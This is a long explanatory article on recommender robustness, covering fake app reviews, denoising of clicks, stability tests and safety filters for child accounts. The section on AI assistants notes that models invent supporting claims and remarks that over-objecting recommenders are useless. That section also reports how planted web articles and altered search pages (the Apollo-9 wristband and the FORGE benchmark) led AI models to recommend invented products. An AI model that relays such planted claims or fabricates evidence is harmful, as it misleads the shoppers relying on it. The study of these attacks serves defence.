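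A simple comparison could mislead, because an app that is becoming popular may attract both more downloads and more fake reviews. Gu and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on differences in the number of fake reviews that come from an outside influence with no other connection to the app's ranking. The estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that no other connection exists.

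Doubling the number of fake five-star reviews improved an app's ranking by 11.1 per cent, or 82 positions, within a week. Surprisingly, doubling the number of fake one-star reviews also improved it, by 9.2 per cent, or 68 positions. Both results imply a typical position of about 739.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the number of reviews mattered more than whether they were positive or negative. Additional reviews of any kind may make an app more visible, and bad reviews do little damage if readers recognise them as fake. In the researchers' text analysis, the fake positive reviews closely resembled genuine ones, while the fake negative reviews were easier to tell apart. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the analysis did not observe how customers read the reviews.

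The effects were stronger for free apps, for games and, according to the journal's *Research Spotlights* (2026), for apps from large developers. People probably check reviews less carefully when they have no money at stake or already know the developer.

After about a month, the effect turned negative as Apple found and removed the reviews, and the correction took up to six months. A developer who buys praise therefore gets a short boost followed by a penalty. One-star reviews meant to harm a rival also help it at first and hurt it later, so whether the sabotage succeeds overall depends on the size of the later fall.

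Gu and colleagues could measure this because they could identify suspect reviews from Apple's removals and see each app's position in its charts. However, their method counts fake reviews that Apple missed as genuine, and these may be the most convincing fakes. Unlike TikTok's feed, the charts are not tailored to each user, so the result cannot be applied to Romania. It does show that a signal can have the opposite of its apparent effect, since one-star reviews meant to put people off the app brought it more customers.

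### When an AI assistant reads the reviews

People now also ask AI assistants for recommendations, and many assistants search the web before they answer. Sellers can target these assistants through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI systems cite it. GEO can be done honestly, but some companies use it to spread invented articles and reviews.

In March 2026, the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster demonstrated this with a fictitious fitness wristband called Apollo-9. Its invented features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). Two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband after a GEO service had received more than a dozen promotional articles. This took hours according to Cheng, but days according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors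 Astray* (2026). Some providers also offer to plant false information about a customer's competitors (CGTN, 2026).

ByteDance said that its assistant, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if Alibaba's claim is true, an assistant can still repeat a false claim from a page it has retrieved.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how often this works, which a single demonstration cannot show. They wrote shopping questions for 225 real products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants, and saved ten search results for each. They then replaced the main real brand on some of the pages with an invented one and left the rest of each page unchanged. They counted a model as fooled if its answer recommended the invented brand, which never happened in 275 trials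 with unaltered pages.

Altering the top three pages fooled the twelve models in 42.7 per cent of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 13.3 to 73.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, and the rate for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was about three times as high. The models were fooled most often where they had little information about real brands. The average was 81.7 per cent for restaurants and 22.8 per cent for phones and computers.

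In a smaller test with six open-weights models and digital products, a single altered page fooled the models in 2 to 27 per cent of cases when it came first in the search results, but in only 1 to 4 per cent when it appeared in any lower position. The top position is also relatively open to attackers, because in more than half of the searches the first result was a forum, blog or similar site where any account holder can post.

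The models sometimes made up supporting evidence. Two of them recommended an invented screen protector with claims that appeared nowhere in the altered pages, such as that technical communities often recommended it. Luo and Chen tested two models with and without extra reasoning, and switching it off reduced the share of fooled answers by 18 percentage points in one and 9 in the other.

Luo and Chen tried four defences:

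| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | Rose by 10.5 percentage points on average | More users see the fake |
| Allowing only brands the model would name without searching | Filter removed 95% | Lost 68% of genuine recommendations |
| Allowing only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Filter removed 90% | Lost 63% of genuine recommendations |
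| Moving forums and blogs below other sources | Fell by 17% | No genuine recommendations discarded |

The test of the four-page rule was also easy, because the attack altered only three pages, and a seller who knew the rule could alter a fourth.

FORGE measures the effect of a false page already in the search results, not how hard it is to get it there. Each altered page kept the real page's position, whereas a seller would have to compete for one. On the other hand, Luo and Chen did not search for the most persuasive wording. Eleven of the twelve models recommended the fake more often when they replaced whole pages with invented reviews than when they changed only the brand.

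## Accidental clicks, gifts and shared accounts: attempts to clean the record

Even without fake likes or paid reviews, a person's record contains noisy signals, such as mis-clicks, gifts and other people's viewing. Detectors for fake accounts do not find these, so researchers have looked for other ways to identify unreliable entries.

### People disagree with themselves

Some of the noise comes from people's changing opinions. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35 per cent always gave the same score. About 50 per cent used two different scores, and 15 per cent used three or more.

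Researchers in an earlier experiment had people rate the same films more than once and concluded that no recommender could predict ratings perfectly. This limit was later named the "magic barrier". *Less Can Be More* (2023) credits Said and colleagues with estimating it from the inconsistency of users' ratings.

The usual accuracy score for predicted ratings is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and rating. The best possible prediction is the average of the ratings that a person would give an item on different occasions. The remaining error comes from the spread around that average:

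magic barrier = √((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_N²) / N)

N is the number of ratings, and each σ is the standard deviation of one person's repeated ratings of one item. Suppose that the 35 per cent never vary, the 50 per cent split their ratings evenly between two neighbouring scores, and the 15 per cent split theirs evenly among three. The variances are then 0, 0.25 and 0.67, their weighted average is 0.225, and the barrier is 0.47 points. A recommender error well below that would more likely come from luck or overfitting than from better modelling of people's tastes.

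The measured barrier also changes from one round of ratings to the next. In this example, it would typically change by about 0.05 in a test with 100 ratings, but by less than 0.002 with 80,000. Jasberg and Sizov compared three recommenders in every round, and the ranking changed between rounds, even though one was the best possible by design.

### Using training to find doubtful clicks

Researchers cannot check whether a click was accidental by asking the user to repeat it, the way they can check a film rating. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, therefore looked in the training process for signs of unreliable clicks.

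A neural recommender trained on all clicks from a Norwegian news site had a recall of 0.308 for its top 20 recommendations. Leaving out the clicks that led to less than 10 seconds of reading raised recall to 0.404. For book purchases on Amazon, leaving out books that the buyer rated below three stars raised recall from 0.0265 to 0.0293.

Most logs contain no such ratings or reading times, so the method relies on how well the model fits each click:

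1. The model predicts a probability ŷ that the user clicked on the item. If the user did click, the loss is −ln ŷ. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.61.
2. Early in training, the model learns patterns that many records share. The loss on genuine clicks falls quickly. Unreliable clicks keep a higher loss, probably because they involve items that resemble those the user ignored.
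3. Later, the model memorises the unreliable clicks as well, and the losses of both groups end up about the same.

Denoising has to start before the third stage. Wang and colleagues proposed two ways to do it. The truncated loss ignores any click whose ordinary loss L is above a threshold τ:

L_truncated = 0 if the user clicked and L > τ; otherwise L_truncated = L.

The method sets τ so that it drops a chosen share of the data. After T training steps, that share is min(αT, ε_max), where α controls how fast it grows and ε_max is its upper limit. The share starts at zero because early losses are a poor guide to which clicks are reliable.

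The reweighted loss keeps every click but gives doubtful ones less influence:

L_reweighted = ŷ^β × L.

With β = 0.2, a click with a prediction of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.98, one with a prediction of 0.2 gets 0.72, and an extreme outlier at 0.01 still gets 0.40.

Across three datasets, the truncated loss improved three neural recommenders by an average of 5 to 13 per cent, and the reweighted loss improved them by 2 to 14 per cent. But the truncated loss was poor at singling out low-rated purchases. On the Amazon data it dropped nearly half of them, yet they made up only about 10 per cent of everything it dropped. Accuracy still improved, and the gains were largest when the limit on dropped data was between 10 and 30 per cent. Performance fell sharply when the limit was above 40 per cent.

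### Checking clicks against purchases

Another approach compares several kinds of behaviour. A view that leads to a purchase is better evidence of interest than a view alone. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RMBRec*, learn three vectors for each user, one each from views, additions to the shopping basket and purchases. They then use contrastive learning to move the vector from a person's views towards the one from the same person's purchases and away from other people's. A second part of the training penalises the model if it predicts some behaviours much better than others.

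On data from the shopping site Taobao, RMBRec placed the user's next purchase in its top 10 recommendations for 14.6 per cent of users, compared with 12.6 per cent for the best competing method and 2.5 per cent for a standard model that used only purchases. Without the contrastive step, RMBRec's rate fell to 10.9 per cent.

Extra behaviour data can also make recommendations worse. On data from Tmall, another shopping site, removing all basket records raised the hit rate from 15.5 to 19.0 per cent. Only 0.12 per cent of purchases there had a matching basket record. On Beibei, where 97 per cent did, removing the basket records cut the hit rate by 38 per cent. A platform could check this overlap before training, but only a very high or very low figure is informative. On Taobao, just 15 per cent of purchases had a matching basket record, yet removing the basket records still cut the hit rate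 by 30 per cent.

Cross-checking does not help with gifts. Someone who buys a pram for a friend may compare several prams, put one in the basket and pay for it. All three records agree, although the buyer has no further interest in prams. Because RMBRec treats purchases as the most reliable sign of a person's interests, it would adjust the other vectors to fit the gift.

### The thriller fan who also likes opera

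The main objection to loss-based denoising is that it can remove genuine clicks that the model fits badly because they are unusual. Suppose a user has clicked on 45 thrillers and 5 operas. The model has nine times as much evidence about thrillers, so it predicts those clicks with a probability of 0.82, a loss of 0.2, and the opera clicks with a probability of 0.50, a loss of 0.7. A rule that drops the 10 per cent of this user's clicks with the highest loss deletes all five opera clicks.

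The system now has no direct evidence that this user likes opera, and further training can make the mistake look correct. Wang and colleagues found that the losses of unreliable clicks grew very large under the truncated loss, because the model was no longer being fitted to them. The loss on the opera click would grow in the same way. An accuracy test might not reveal the problem either. If the held-out items are nine thrillers and one opera, a system that recommends only thrillers can still reach a recall of 0.9.

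The original truncated loss compares clicks from many users at once, so it doesn't remove exactly 10 per cent of each person's clicks. It may remove none from a user with common tastes and far more than 10 per cent from someone with unusual tastes. The reweighted loss has a milder effect. With β = 0.2, it gives the opera clicks a weight of 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the thrillers.

Filters for star ratings can make the same mistake. In *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering*, Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues (2025) describe methods that would flag a generous user's unusually low score for an action film with good prospects, though the user may just have disliked the film. They also warn against confusing noise with serendipity, the unplanned discovery of something worthwhile, and the five opera clicks could be the start of such a discovery.

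### Telling hard examples from noise

Researchers call genuine clicks that a model fits badly "hard examples". They have tried to separate these clicks from noise by looking at changes over time, the model's losses for each individual user and the meaning of the items.

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation*, track each click's loss over several rounds of training. They expect the losses of hard examples to vary more than those of noise, so they average each click's losses and subtract more when the losses vary more. An opera click whose loss moves between 0.3 and 1.1 would be more likely to be kept than one whose loss stays at 0.7. Their method also changes the label of the most suspicious clicks from "chosen" to "not chosen", which keeps more data in use. But if it relabels genuine opera clicks, the model learns that the user rejected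 opera, which is worse than discarding the clicks.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, compare each click only with the same user's other clicks. They added random clicks equal to 30 per cent of the original ones to a news dataset. The share of original clicks in the range where the losses of original and random clicks overlapped was 19.6 per cent across all users, but only 4.3 per cent within individual users. Much of the overlap had come from comparing users who are easy to predict with users who are not.

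Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fixed 10 per cent cut would remove genuine clicks from a user with no noisy ones, so their method, PLD, deletes no clicks. At each training step it draws a few of the user's clicks at random and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−loss/τ), where τ controls how strongly the method favours low losses. With a matrix factorisation model, PLD's top-20 recall was 2 to 7 per cent higher than the best competing method's on three datasets.

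PLD protects people whose whole record is unusual, but it does little to protect a minority taste within one record. With five candidates per step and τ = 0.1, both values that Zhang and colleagues tested, the method would pick an opera click in about one step in 1,000, compared with one in ten under ordinary training.

A shared account makes this worse. If a niece watches 45 cartoons on her uncle's account and he watches five documentaries, the model fits the cartoons better. A loss-based filter would then treat the uncle's documentaries as noise and remove them.

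Song, Chao and Liu (2025), in *Hard vs. Noise*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to judge doubtful cases. A trained recommender first selects clicked items with low scores and unclicked items with high scores. The language model then rates how well each item suits the user as high, middling or low, once from a written profile of the user and once from descriptions of items the user has chosen. Items rated high both times count as hard examples, and the rest count as noise. Because language models make mistakes, the method uses these labels to guide training rather than simply deleting the clicks.

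This could work well for related interests, such as headphones and a guitar. It is less promising for opera, because the second rating relies on the chosen items that the recommender scores highest. For this user those are thrillers, so a better language model would receive the same one-sided description.

Song and colleagues' method scored on average 45 per cent higher than plain LightGCN, a graph-based recommender. LLaRD, an earlier method that also uses a language model, had already achieved most of that gain, and the new method improved on its recall for the top 20 by only about 1 per cent. Each round of training took about six to seven times as long as without denoising, not counting the time the language model needed for its ratings.

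### Rare items and popularity bias

The opera problem also affects the catalogue as a whole. Models have less data about unpopular items, so they may fit genuine clicks on them badly. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, June 2026) gives an example from Yelp, a business review site. Early in one model's training, genuine records of unpopular businesses had higher losses than noisy records.

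They prove that if unpopular items tend to have higher losses, any method that lowers a click's weight as its loss rises shifts influence towards popular items. Suppose popular items account for 80 per cent of clicks and unpopular ones for 20, a ratio of 4 to 1. If denoising gives them average weights of 0.95 and 0.80, the effective ratio becomes (0.95 × 80)/(0.80 × 20), or 4.75 to 1. In their experiments, systems with denoising often recommended fewer different items than systems without it.

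Their remedy, Popularity-Aware Denoising (PAD), is cautious with unpopular items. It gives each click the weight

(1 − s) + s × ŷ^α, where s = (the item's popularity / the highest popularity)^η.

With their usual settings, α = 0.2 and η = 0.5, a click on the most popular thriller in the example above has a weight of 0.96. A click on an opera with 1 per cent of that popularity has s = 0.1 and a weight of 0.99. The weighting fixes the opera problem because opera happens to be unpopular on the service as a whole. It would not help an opera fan whose five unusual clicks were on blockbuster thrillers, and it protects an accidental click on an obscure video as much as a genuine one.

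The second weakness matters most for new items, which have few clicks by definition. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at Kuaishou, report in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* that new items are more prone to noisy signals, for reasons such as clickbait and position on the screen. Their method corrects doubtful labels with the model's own estimates, based on how uncertain the label is and how new the item is. It is therefore more cautious about new items, whereas PAD treats few clicks as a reason for trust. An old opera recording and a new clickbait video can have the same number of clicks, so a system needs to take into account an item's age as well as its popularity.

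PAD improved simpler models. On Yelp, it raised recall for the top 50 recommendations from 0.086 to 0.097 with one type of matrix factorisation, while the best earlier denoising method reached 0.089. Switching to LightGCN without any denoising helped more, giving a recall of 0.122, and adding PAD lowered this to 0.114. On Amazon books too, plain LightGCN matched or beat every denoising method in the main comparison. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some noise by passing information between neighbouring users and items.

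Other papers disagree about whether denoising helps LightGCN at all. Three of them tested the truncated loss with this model on versions of the Yelp data:

| Study | Measure | Plain LightGCN | With truncated loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Recall, top 20 | 0.101 | 0.122 | +20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recall, top 20 | 0.067 | 0.053 | −20% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Recall, top 50 | 0.122 | 0.099 | −19% |

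The studies prepared their data and tuned their models differently, so their scores are not comparable. The change in direction is still a reason not to rely on the gains in any single paper. A platform would have to test a denoising method on its own data and model.

### How studies decide which clicks are mistakes

To check a denoising method, researchers need to know which clicks were mistakes, and logs rarely show this. They can instead infer mistakes from what the user did next. Wang and colleagues treated news visits of less than 10 seconds as unreliable, which applied to 59 per cent of the clicks in the dataset they used. Some of those clicks may not have been mistakes, because a reader who wants only a football score can find it within seconds.

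Ratings are an imperfect substitute too. A two-star review of a crime novel may come from someone who loves crime novels but found this one dull. That reader bought the book deliberately and may want a better one of the same kind. Conversely, a gift counts as genuine if the buyer rates it five stars. The cut-off also varies by dataset. Zeng and colleagues treat ratings below three as noise on Amazon and Yelp, but below five on MovieLens, so even a four-star film counts as noise there.

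Other studies add random clicks to the data and test how well a method still works. The researchers know exactly which clicks they added, but random clicks may be easier to detect than real mistakes. A person who taps the wrong video usually hits one the recommender chose for them, so it probably resembles the rest of their record, while a random click can land on anything in the catalogue. Gifts and shared accounts leave groups of related clicks rather than scattered ones.

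In their evidence for PLD, Zhang and colleagues counted every click in the original news data as normal, including any real mistakes. Their finding that noise stands out within a user's record therefore applies to the random clicks they added and may not apply to an accidental click or a niece's cartoons. Cai and colleagues likewise tested RMBRec by randomly adding or removing up to 50 per cent of the records of views and baskets.

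Song and colleagues' comparison of hard and noisy examples is even more artificial. For part of it, they drew three items a user had not chosen and called the one with the highest predicted score "hard". For "noisy" examples, they took items the user had chosen in the hidden test data and presented them to the model as unchosen. The two groups had similar losses, which supports the claim that loss alone cannot separate them, but neither group contained an accidental click.

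A more realistic test would ask people soon after they click on something whether they meant to click, whom it was for and whether they wanted more like it. Researchers could then distinguish accidents, gifts and disappointments instead of labelling them all "noise". The answers would also show how often a denoising method deletes real people's minority interests.

### Letting users correct the record

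Some services let users correct the record themselves. Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist from their taste profile, Amazon lets customers stop a purchase from affecting their recommendations, and Netflix lets members hide titles from their viewing history or keep separate profiles. These tools suit the cases that loss-based methods handle worst, because users know which purchases were presents and when someone else was watching on their account.

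The effect of a correction depends on how the platform applies it. If the platform removes the pram only from the history it reads at each request, the buyer may stop seeing prams. But until the platform retrains its model without the purchase, the model can still link prams to the buyer's other items and so affect other customers. Separate profiles avoid mixing histories in the first place, but only if people switch every time.

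None of the denoising studies above tested such tools. The closest evidence is the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which removing unreliable records raised recall by 31 per cent for news and 11 per cent for books. These gains probably overstate the benefit of a correction tool, because the researchers removed every record that met their definition of a mistake, for all users, and tested the system only on items that had satisfied people. Real users would miss many mistakes and ignore others, just as most people in the Kuaishou data never flagged a video.

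Asking users for more feedback can make a service less pleasant to use, as He and colleagues note. A platform can instead get more out of the feedback it already has. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which extends the 2020 study, used sparse ratings to train the model before denoising or to refine it afterwards, and both improved the results.

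A platform could also use denoising to decide what to ask users. The system could detect that the five opera clicks form a group and, instead of deleting them, ask the user once whether to recommend more opera. The same question about cartoons would help the uncle, as long as he answers it rather than his niece.

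## Testing with fake users and unusual profiles

A denoising method can raise accuracy while discarding the data that shows a user likes opera, so a robustness test has to measure more than accuracy. One simple test is to add fake users to the training data and check what changes for the real ones. Betello tried this in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) on two recommenders that learn from the order of a user's actions. SASRec assigns a weight to each past item, and GRU4Rec processes the history one item at a time.

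The data came from MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M, and from check-ins in New York and Tokyo on the location app Foursquare. Some fake users chose items at random, some favoured popular items and some favoured unpopular ones. On the film data, others watched only one genre. The number of fake users ranged from 1 to 20 per cent of the number of original users, and their histories were as long as the average real user's. Betello tested the models only on real users, by hiding each person's latest action.

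Adding fake users to the data hardly changed accuracy. GRU4Rec's nDCG for the top 20 stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 on MovieLens-100K, and SASRec's recall for the top 10 stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 on MovieLens-1M. The recommendation lists changed much more. With GRU4Rec on MovieLens-1M, only about 10 of the films in a real user's top 20 stayed there when the data included fake users.

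### How a list can change while its score stays the same

If the hidden film is third in a list of five, it adds 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. A perfect list would score 1, so nDCG is 0.5. If retraining keeps that film third and replaces the other four, nDCG is still 0.5, even though the two lists share only one film.

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, proposed a measure that detects such changes. Rank-list sensitivity is the average similarity between the list each user gets from the original model and the list from a model trained on altered data. Despite the name, a higher value means a more stable recommender. There are two common ways to calculate the similarity:

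- Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number of different items in the two lists together. In the example it is 1/9, or 0.11.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top item, then the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the upper places more weight.

With the usual setting, RBO gives short lists a low score even when they are identical, only 0.41 for lists of five. In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) therefore divide the score by the highest value it can reach. Their version, FRBO, gives identical lists a score of 1 and the two lists in the example a score of 0.14.

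The four new films may suit the user as well as the old ones did, but *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that a recommender gets no credit for a relevant item that is missing from the hidden data.

### One altered click, or just a new seed

Oh and colleagues altered a single record in datasets of more than 100,000 records, the largest of which had more than a million, and kept everything else about the training the same, including its random choices. Across four models and four datasets, the rank-biased overlap (RBO) between the full rankings before and after the change was mostly 0.75 to 0.95. Two randomly shuffled rankings would score about 0.5. Accuracy stayed almost the same. For one model, the average of 1 divided by the hidden item's rank fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241.

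They give two reasons. A changed record alters one update of the model, which alters every later update. Training also rewards the model for ranking the correct next item highly, but not for keeping the rest of the list in any particular order.

CASPER, a method by Oh and colleagues, looks for an influential training record by finding the one with the most later records connected to it through shared users or items. On the Foursquare data, deleting a random record left one model's recommendation lists with a rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.93 with the original lists, while deleting the record that CASPER chose reduced the RBO to 0.67. Changing the location in that record to an unpopular one reduced it to 0.52, close to the result of a random shuffle. CASPER works best on models that train on records in time order. It makes lists unstable but doesn't steer them towards any product.

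These results invite the conclusion that one stranger's click can rearrange everybody's recommendations. That is true, but so can almost anything else. Betello and colleagues trained the same models twice on identical data and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting values. Most accuracy scores differed by less than 1 per cent, but the lists differed greatly. Their results provide a baseline for the fake-user experiment:

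| Dataset and model | Similarity measure (top 20) | New seed, no fake users | Fake users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, GRU4Rec | Jaccard | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| MovieLens-100K, SASRec | FRBO | 0.47 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| MovieLens-100K, GRU4Rec, single-genre fakes | FRBO | 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Foursquare Tokyo, SASRec | FRBO | 0.42 | about 0.01 |

On the film data, fake users changed the lists no more than a new seed did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software and settings, and Betello does not say whether the runs with and without fake users shared a seed. Fake users had a much larger effect than a new seed only on the Tokyo data. The lists there had almost nothing in common even when fake users made up 1 per cent, or about 23 accounts, and adding 20 times as many made little difference. Something else may therefore also have differed between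 the two runs.

Comparison with a baseline can also show that an effect is real. Betello and colleagues trained SASRec on MovieLens-1M and measured the Jaccard similarity between recommendation lists. Changing only the random seed gave a similarity of 0.57. Removing the oldest ten films from every user's training history reduced it to 0.37, although nDCG fell by less than 0.1 per cent. Removing the latest ten reduced it to 0.11 and cut nDCG by 56 per cent. The oldest films therefore influenced what people were recommended but had almost no effect on the accuracy score.

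### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure that a platform could follow before it releases a model:

1. Train the model several times on the original data with different seeds, and measure how similar the lists are. This is the baseline.
2. Corrupt the data in a way that matches a real problem, such as adding fake accounts, inserting random clicks or mixing two people's histories.
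3. Repeat with increasing amounts of corruption, again using several seeds.
4. Compare the lists with the baseline, and record accuracy and the exposure of any item an attacker might promote.
5. Report the results for the worst-affected groups as well as the average.

Suppose the baseline similarity is 0.55 and varies by 0.02 between runs. If similarity is 0.54 with 1 per cent fake users and 0.45 with 5 per cent, only the second drop is large enough to detect. Without the baseline, both figures would look like severe damage.

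A platform can test the effect of a user's recent history by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only its input history. Differences in the recommendations then can't come from the model's starting seed. If inserting three cartoons among a documentary viewer's last 50 videos changes half the recommended list, the cartoons caused the change, provided the system has no other source of randomness.

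The fifth step matters because recommendations are less stable for some users than for others. Oh and colleagues found that the 20% of users with the least accurate recommendations also had the least stable ones.

Some software automates parts of this procedure. ShillingREC, a library that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, runs common fake-profile attacks against different models under the same conditions. *RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that can also remove part of each user's history, falsify details such as age, and report results by group. In a demonstration on MovieLens-100K, the recommenders performed much worse for women, who made up 26 per cent of the training data. Every model's average score fell when the researchers raised women's share of the test data to 50 per cent, but this largely repeats the first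 finding, because women's results now counted for more of the average. Ovaisi and colleagues ran few trials on one dataset and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

Stability should not be the only goal, because a recommender that always shows everyone the same ten bestsellers is perfectly stable but useless to anyone who wants something else. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that a matrix factorisation model gave users more power to change their own recommendations than a recurrent model did, but was less stable. A good test suite therefore includes both actions that should barely change the list, such as one accidental click, and actions that should clearly change it, such as pressing "Not Interested" on five videos from the same creator.

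### Profiles with an expected result

A behavioural test gives the system a chosen input and checks its response against a rule. This is useful when nobody knows the one correct list. A tester cannot say which ten films a new user should see, but can say that the list should not be empty. For a video service, tests with edge-case profiles might look like this:

| Profile | Test input | Expected result |
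|---|---|---|
| Empty | A new account with no history | A varied list and no error |
| One item | A single horror film | Some related films, but not only horror |
| Very long | 100,000 actions, with a new interest in the last 500 | The new interest appears, and the page loads in normal time |
| Contradictory | Ten full views of a creator's videos, then "Not Interested" on that creator | The explicit instruction takes priority |
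| Two people | One person's documentaries mixed with another's football | Both interests appear |
| Child on an adult's account | An adult's history plus cartoons, before and after someone turns on the child setting | Before: cartoons do not crowd out the adult's interests. After: no restricted items |

In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule that links a change in the input to a change in the output. For example, adding a horror film to a user's viewing history should not lower the rank of other horror films. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, warn that a test may fail because the software is faulty or because the rule does not suit the case. A viewer who has just finished the last film in a horror series may well want something else. Passing every test also does not prove that the software has no faults.

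Standard experiments leave out some of these profiles. Oh and colleagues removed users with fewer than 10 actions, and Betello removed those with fewer than five. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, found that researchers often choose such limits arbitrarily, which can discard useful data or treat users as well understood when they have too little history. Users with short histories are common. *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026) reports that 20 to 30 per cent of users in a live news service had little or no history.

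*Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) is the best published example of what behavioural tests can catch. The researchers built a test package called RecList and used it on systems that suggest additions to a shopping basket, with data from a sportswear shop. Two of the systems had almost the same top-10 hit rate, 0.197 for an open method called prod2vec and 0.199 for a Google service. But prod2vec did 40 per cent better on rare products, while Google's service did three times as well on the most viewed ones. Prod2vec was also particularly good at predicting Asics products and slightly worse on Nike, a difference that would matter to a shop about to run a Nike campaign but that the hit rate would not reveal.

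RecList also measures how far off wrong recommendations are. If the hidden film is *When Harry Met Sally*, both *You've Got Mail* and *Terminator* count as misses, but the first is a reasonable suggestion. The package calculates the distance between each wrong recommendation and the correct one in a space where similar products lie close together.

A newer kind of test checks whether the system detects when an interest has ended. *ClawRec* (2026) uses simulated users who go through a series of life events. One user looks for food containers before a trip, plans low-sodium meals to take along, and later needs to clean contaminated luggage. The system should retain the dietary restriction but stop recommending containers once the user has them. The same kind of test would suit a user who buys a pram for a friend.

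### Restricted items and the limits of a clean result

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a system recommends restricted items, so these need a pass-or-fail test, in which a single prohibited film on a child's list is a failure. Even if a test finds no failures, the system may still produce many.

Suppose a platform generates 3,000 independent lists for child accounts and finds no restricted items. If a fraction p of all such lists contained restricted items, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent, and that rate would still mean 1,000 bad lists in every million. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the system would pass the test about 74 per cent of the time.

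If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million independent lists with no failures. A hundred lists from each of 30 profiles do not count as 3,000 independent tests, because an error that depends on an unusual profile may never appear among those 30.

Platforms can avoid some of this sampling. If a separate filter removes restricted items, engineers can run every item in the catalogue through it under every age setting. With 50,000 films and 10 settings, that is 500,000 quick checks, and engineers don't have to estimate how often the filter itself fails. Restricted items can still reach users through wrong labels, missing age information and routes that bypass the filter. Random samples and deliberate searches for likely failures remain useful for finding these problems.

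Some restrictions apply to one person. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, built a benchmark for recommenders that talk with users who may have a phobia, a history of self-harm or a child to protect. It covers 24,408 films and 9,722 games. Parental guides rate each film from 0 to 3 in five areas, such as violence and frightening scenes. For each sensitivity, the benchmark calculates

risk = (w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅) / (3 × (w₁ + … + w₅)),

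where s is the film's rating in an area and w is how much that area matters for the sensitivity. If only violence and frightening scenes matter, and equally, a film rated 2 and 3 has a risk of 5/6, or 0.83. If viewers have reported a specific trigger, such as needles, the risk rises to 1 whatever the ratings. A film fails if its risk exceeds a set threshold.

The rule for games is weaker. A game with content the user wants to avoid gets a risk score that depends on its age rating, from 0.2 for games suitable for everyone to 1.0 for adults-only games. A game rated for teenagers scores 0.6, so it could pass under a higher threshold despite containing that content.

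Hao and colleagues also trained models to follow these restrictions, which cut violations by up to 96.5 per cent compared with the system that otherwise gave the best recommendations. For restricted items, however, the number of remaining violations matters more than the percentage reduction. If the original system failed in 10 per cent of cases, a 96.5 per cent cut would still leave 3,500 failures per million cases. The benchmark also uses a language model to infer each person's sensitivities from Reddit conversations, so it cannot count violations of sensitivities that the model missed.

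### Recommenders that answer in words

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested whether language-model recommenders notice when a user's request makes no sense or cannot be fulfilled. They wrote 4,623 faulty requests about films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Some left out necessary information, some contradicted the user's history, some relied on facts the system did not have, and some went beyond legal or safety limits. One user, for example, wanted a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue did not list type sizes.

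Eleven models noticed the problem in an average of 51.5 per cent of cases. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, noticed it in 60.0 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did so in only 19.1 per cent. Models that noticed a problem could usually identify it and respond sensibly. The share of answers with serious fabrications ranged from 1.8 per cent for one Qwen3.5 model to 53.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

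The detection score covers only faulty requests, so a model that objected to every request would score 100 per cent but be useless as a recommender. A platform would also need to count objections to reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to write the test, and also tested both models on it.

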